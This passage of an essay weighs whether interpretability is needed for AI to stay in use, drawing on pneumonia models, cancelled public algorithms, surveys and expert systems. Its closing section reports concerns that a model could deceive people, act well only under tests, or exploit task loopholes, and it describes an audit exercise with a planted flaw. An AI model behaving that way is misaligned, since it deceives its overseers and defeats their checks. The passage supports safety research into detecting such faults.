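risk score = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is a fact such as age, and fᵢ is a curve that shows how the risk changes with it. The total is in log-odds, so −2.2 means a 10% chance of death. If the model then subtracts 0.3 for asthma, the predicted risk falls to about 7.6%. A doctor who sees the asthma score can change it to +0.3, which raises the prediction to about 13% and leaves the other scores the same. In R1, by contrast, changing one rule could alter when another rule fired.

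An interpretable model need not be less accurate. On the pneumonia data, the GA2M reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less interpretable method that combines many decision trees. A GA2M also matched the best opaque method in predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, but this GA2M had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the few that mattered most for one patient, but hardly anyone would read them all.

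The pneumonia researchers still cared about accuracy. In a later paper, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), they argued that it was important to look for models that predicted as well as possible.

### Language models stayed in use without being interpretable

Language models are the clearest evidence that people will keep using AI that nobody fully understands. Vast numbers of people were already using them in 2025, when Amodei wrote that no one knows precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

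This refutes the claim that interpretability is necessary for AI in general. It is still plausible that people will not keep using opaque AI where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. But in much everyday use of language models, people can check the output. Someone who asks for a letter can read it before sending it, and a programmer can run the code. Users of Nokia Planner judged its schedules in much the same way.

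Language models also give reasons when asked. A model may give a sensible medical reason that had no part in producing its answer, but that reason can still help a user check the answer. A MYCIN trace listed the rules used but often left out the medical reasons for them. Users who mainly want help judging the advice may well prefer the language model's explanation, even though they learn less about the system from it.

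The narrower claim also has exceptions. Many police forces still use facial recognition, which relies on neural networks, even though mistaken matches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States and some cities have banned it. An officer can compare the two photographs, but this is a limited check, and people harmed by a wrong match usually had no say in whether the police would use the system.

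### Why public bodies cancelled automated systems

If opacity often ended the use of AI, it should appear among the reasons governments give for cancelling systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab research group, examines why public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled 61 automated systems. Half were already in use, and 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. A system could be cancelled for several reasons.

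| Reason or influence | Systems, out of 61 |
| --- | --- |
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
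| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

Opacity has no row of its own, but it contributed to some of the decisions. Los Angeles County tested a system that scored families for the risk of child abuse, and decided not to adopt it because the county could not see how different facts affected the scores. In Massachusetts, a commission on bail reform warned that defendants would struggle to challenge the results of a system whose workings were a company secret, and this influenced the state senate's decision not to introduce one. Opacity may also be part of some of the other reasons. For example, a complaint that a system denied people due process may partly mean that they could not find out why it had decided against them.

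Many people objected to what a system did, and an explanation would not have satisfied them. Boston used an algorithm to plan fairer school bus times, and parents protested because the new times disrupted their lives. The Australian state of Victoria abandoned, after a costly effort, a health record system from the United States that did not meet local requirements. That failure is much closer to those of CONFIG and PEIRS than to the pneumonia case.

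Redden and colleagues counted only systems that had been paused or cancelled, so their figures can't show whether opaque systems were more likely to be stopped. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 systems that critics had wanted to stop, some built from hand-written rules and some from machine learning. Owners had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place, and the other 16 were still in use.

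Johnson and colleagues did not count how often each reason occurred. They compared the histories and identified seven factors that affected whether an owner gave up a system and how long it took:

- whether the people affected used the system themselves or were its subjects
- what the owner hoped to gain from it
- how much other work depended on it
- whether the public knew about it
- whether outsiders could test it
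- how visible the criticism was
- what regulators and lawmakers were willing to do

None of these factors is whether a person could understand the model. A system is harder to remove when other work depends on it. Owners easily switched off a standalone chatbot, but when a court ruled against an algorithm that allocated care, officials had to find another way to assess everyone. The history of expert systems fits this pattern well. RippleDown, which is tied into laboratories' computers, is much harder to remove than a separate program like MYCIN would have been.

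Secrecy sometimes helped a system stay in use. Pittsburgh tested a crime-prediction program for more than a year before the public learned about it and could object. In Jordan, the government would not reveal which signs of poverty an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance, and the system was still in use in 2024. Owners who announced their plans early sometimes dropped the system before it had harmed anyone.

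Opacity could also slow a challenge to a system people already knew about. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received, and nobody in the state government could explain one recipient's cut. It took three years and a court ruling to end the algorithm's use. Lawyers in a similar case in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and about 2,000 hours of their own time. An explanation might have helped people show sooner that something was wrong.

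These cases suggest that opacity can deter a careful buyer, as in Los Angeles County, but can also protect a bad system that is already in use. Neither study can measure the size of these effects. Redden and colleagues relied partly on media reports, and Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct the events. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and those who did may have left out reasons such as cost.

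People can also excuse a decision by claiming that a system is too complex to understand. When one allocation of Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of front-line health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was a fairly simple formula of hand-written rules, according to *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022).

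### What people choose when explanations cost accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants first rated how important it was that AI could be explained, assuming it was accurate. Their ratings averaged about 3.7 out of 5 in two representative samples. They rated explanations as most important for high-stakes decisions, such as parole, and least important for tasks such as organising photographs.

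In two of the studies, participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high.

This is good evidence that people do not treat explanation as an absolute requirement, but their preference for accuracy was modest. Calculated from the published statistics, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation in both studies, so many answers must have been near the middle or favored explanation. The additional effect of high stakes was even smaller. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have made it more attractive.

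*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries that met for five days each in 2019, in Manchester and Coventry. The 36 jurors heard from experts and then chose between three hypothetical systems. An expert system gave full explanations of its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest was as accurate as the human expert and gave partial explanations. A deep neural network was more accurate than the human expert but gave no explanation.

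| Decision | Chose the expert system | Chose the random forest | Chose the neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with a criminal offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group of jurors compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, though, could use an explanation to do better next time. The jurors also doubted that a computer could judge whether someone would reoffend, and they worried more about biased data outside medicine. They seem to have wanted explanations most where they could act on them or had reason to suspect the decision was unfair.

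Some of the difference may come from how the juries were run. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and crime were people who would use the systems, not those subject to their decisions. The jurors were also told how accurate each system was. In real life, people often have to judge that for themselves, and an explanation may be one of the few pieces of evidence they have.

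Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. They have to answer for their decisions, and they often decide whether to use a system. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, though the survey did not measure whether they would accept lower accuracy in exchange. Physicians also put explanation first in the 1981 Stanford survey, which had the same weakness.

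People may not act the way they say they would. Nussberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which people avoided relying on a joke-recommending program when it seemed opaque, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans. This supports the claim that interpretability makes people more likely to use a system, at least for a task where mistakes hardly matter.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

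The philosopher Alex London has argued that doctors should not demand to understand AI better than they understand their treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a plausible explanation can be a poor guide. London thinks it matters more that careful tests show a treatment or a program to be reliable.

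This is a strong argument against requiring all medical AI to be interpretable. It also fits the history of drugs that have stayed in use for generations without a known mechanism, though the comparison has some weaknesses.

Nussberger and colleagues point out that if doctors don't know how a drug works, they may not foresee dangerous side effects when a patient takes it with another drug. They draw on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who calls the habit of accepting answers first and looking for explanations later "intellectual debt". AI systems used together could also interact in harmful ways that people don't foresee. For example, one program might diagnose patients, and another might use those diagnoses to decide who gets a scarce treatment.

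The pneumonia case raises a different problem, because a test on old records would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients in the records died, compared with 11% of the others, because the asthmatics had gone to intensive care. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatic patients will do well when tested on more records from the same hospitals. If doctors then send asthmatic patients home because of the prediction, many more than 5% may die.

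London's argument still holds despite this objection if "careful tests" means trials on real patients under the conditions in which doctors will use the program. Cooper and colleagues also recommended randomised trials where possible. But the researchers rejected the neural network because they were planning a trial and did not want to put patients at risk. Inspecting a model can reveal some dangers before anyone is exposed to them.

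A successful trial may also be weaker evidence for a program than for a drug. A pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a program's performance depends on local records and treatment habits. Several hundred American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found flaws in it, and Johnson and colleagues report that Epic then overhauled the program and recommended that each hospital train it on its own data. Hospitals that do this need to test their own version, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

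### How far the comparison with expert systems goes

Expert systems faced weak competition from opaque AI. An owner who gave one up in 1990 usually went back to human experts or ordinary software, or stopped doing the task. Very few recorded cases therefore involve a choice between a readable system and a much better opaque one. Today's buyers often face that choice, and the surveys suggest that many would choose the better one.

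Expert systems and language models also differ in who maintains them. A company with an expert system usually had to maintain the rules itself, so it suffered directly when nobody could predict the effect of a change. A company that uses a language model normally leaves maintenance to the developer. The customer still has to check the results, but when something inside the model needs fixing, its opacity is mostly the developer's problem. This may be one reason customers tolerate the opacity so well.

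How long a technology seems to last also depends on whether one counts individual systems or the technology as a whole. Gill followed individual systems over about five years. Many language models would look short-lived in a similar study, because developers replace them with newer versions so often. Users move to the next version, so the technology stays in use. Expert systems had no such steady supply of better replacements.

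Popular language models are also used far more widely than any expert system was, so a flaw in one can affect people in many countries and occupations at once. A mistake in XCON's rules affected computer orders at one company. A serious accident with a language model might make governments or customers demand interpretability in a way that they have not so far, though the history of expert systems doesn't show how likely that is.

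### Whether people use AI and whether it is safe

A system can stay in use for years while doing serious harm, so an agency's continued use of a system is poor evidence that it is safe. Australia's automated debt programme, known as robodebt, sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits. Redden and colleagues report that it ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. A similar system in Michigan wrongly accused people of fraud for two years, and some went bankrupt or lost their homes.

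Amodei's main argument for interpretability is about safety, and it does not depend on whether customers accept opaque AI. He worries that training could unintentionally make a model tend to deceive people or seek power. Behavioral tests can't reliably detect such tendencies, because a deceptive model might behave well during them. Examining the model's internal workings would give developers another source of evidence.

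Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to discover what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but people had planted the flaw, and the teams knew there was something to find.

If Amodei is right about the danger, wide use of opaque AI makes interpretability more urgent, because more people are exposed to any hidden fault. In 2025 he expected researchers to be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Developers may have to work on interpretability without much pressure from their customers, who already use language models nobody can fully explain.
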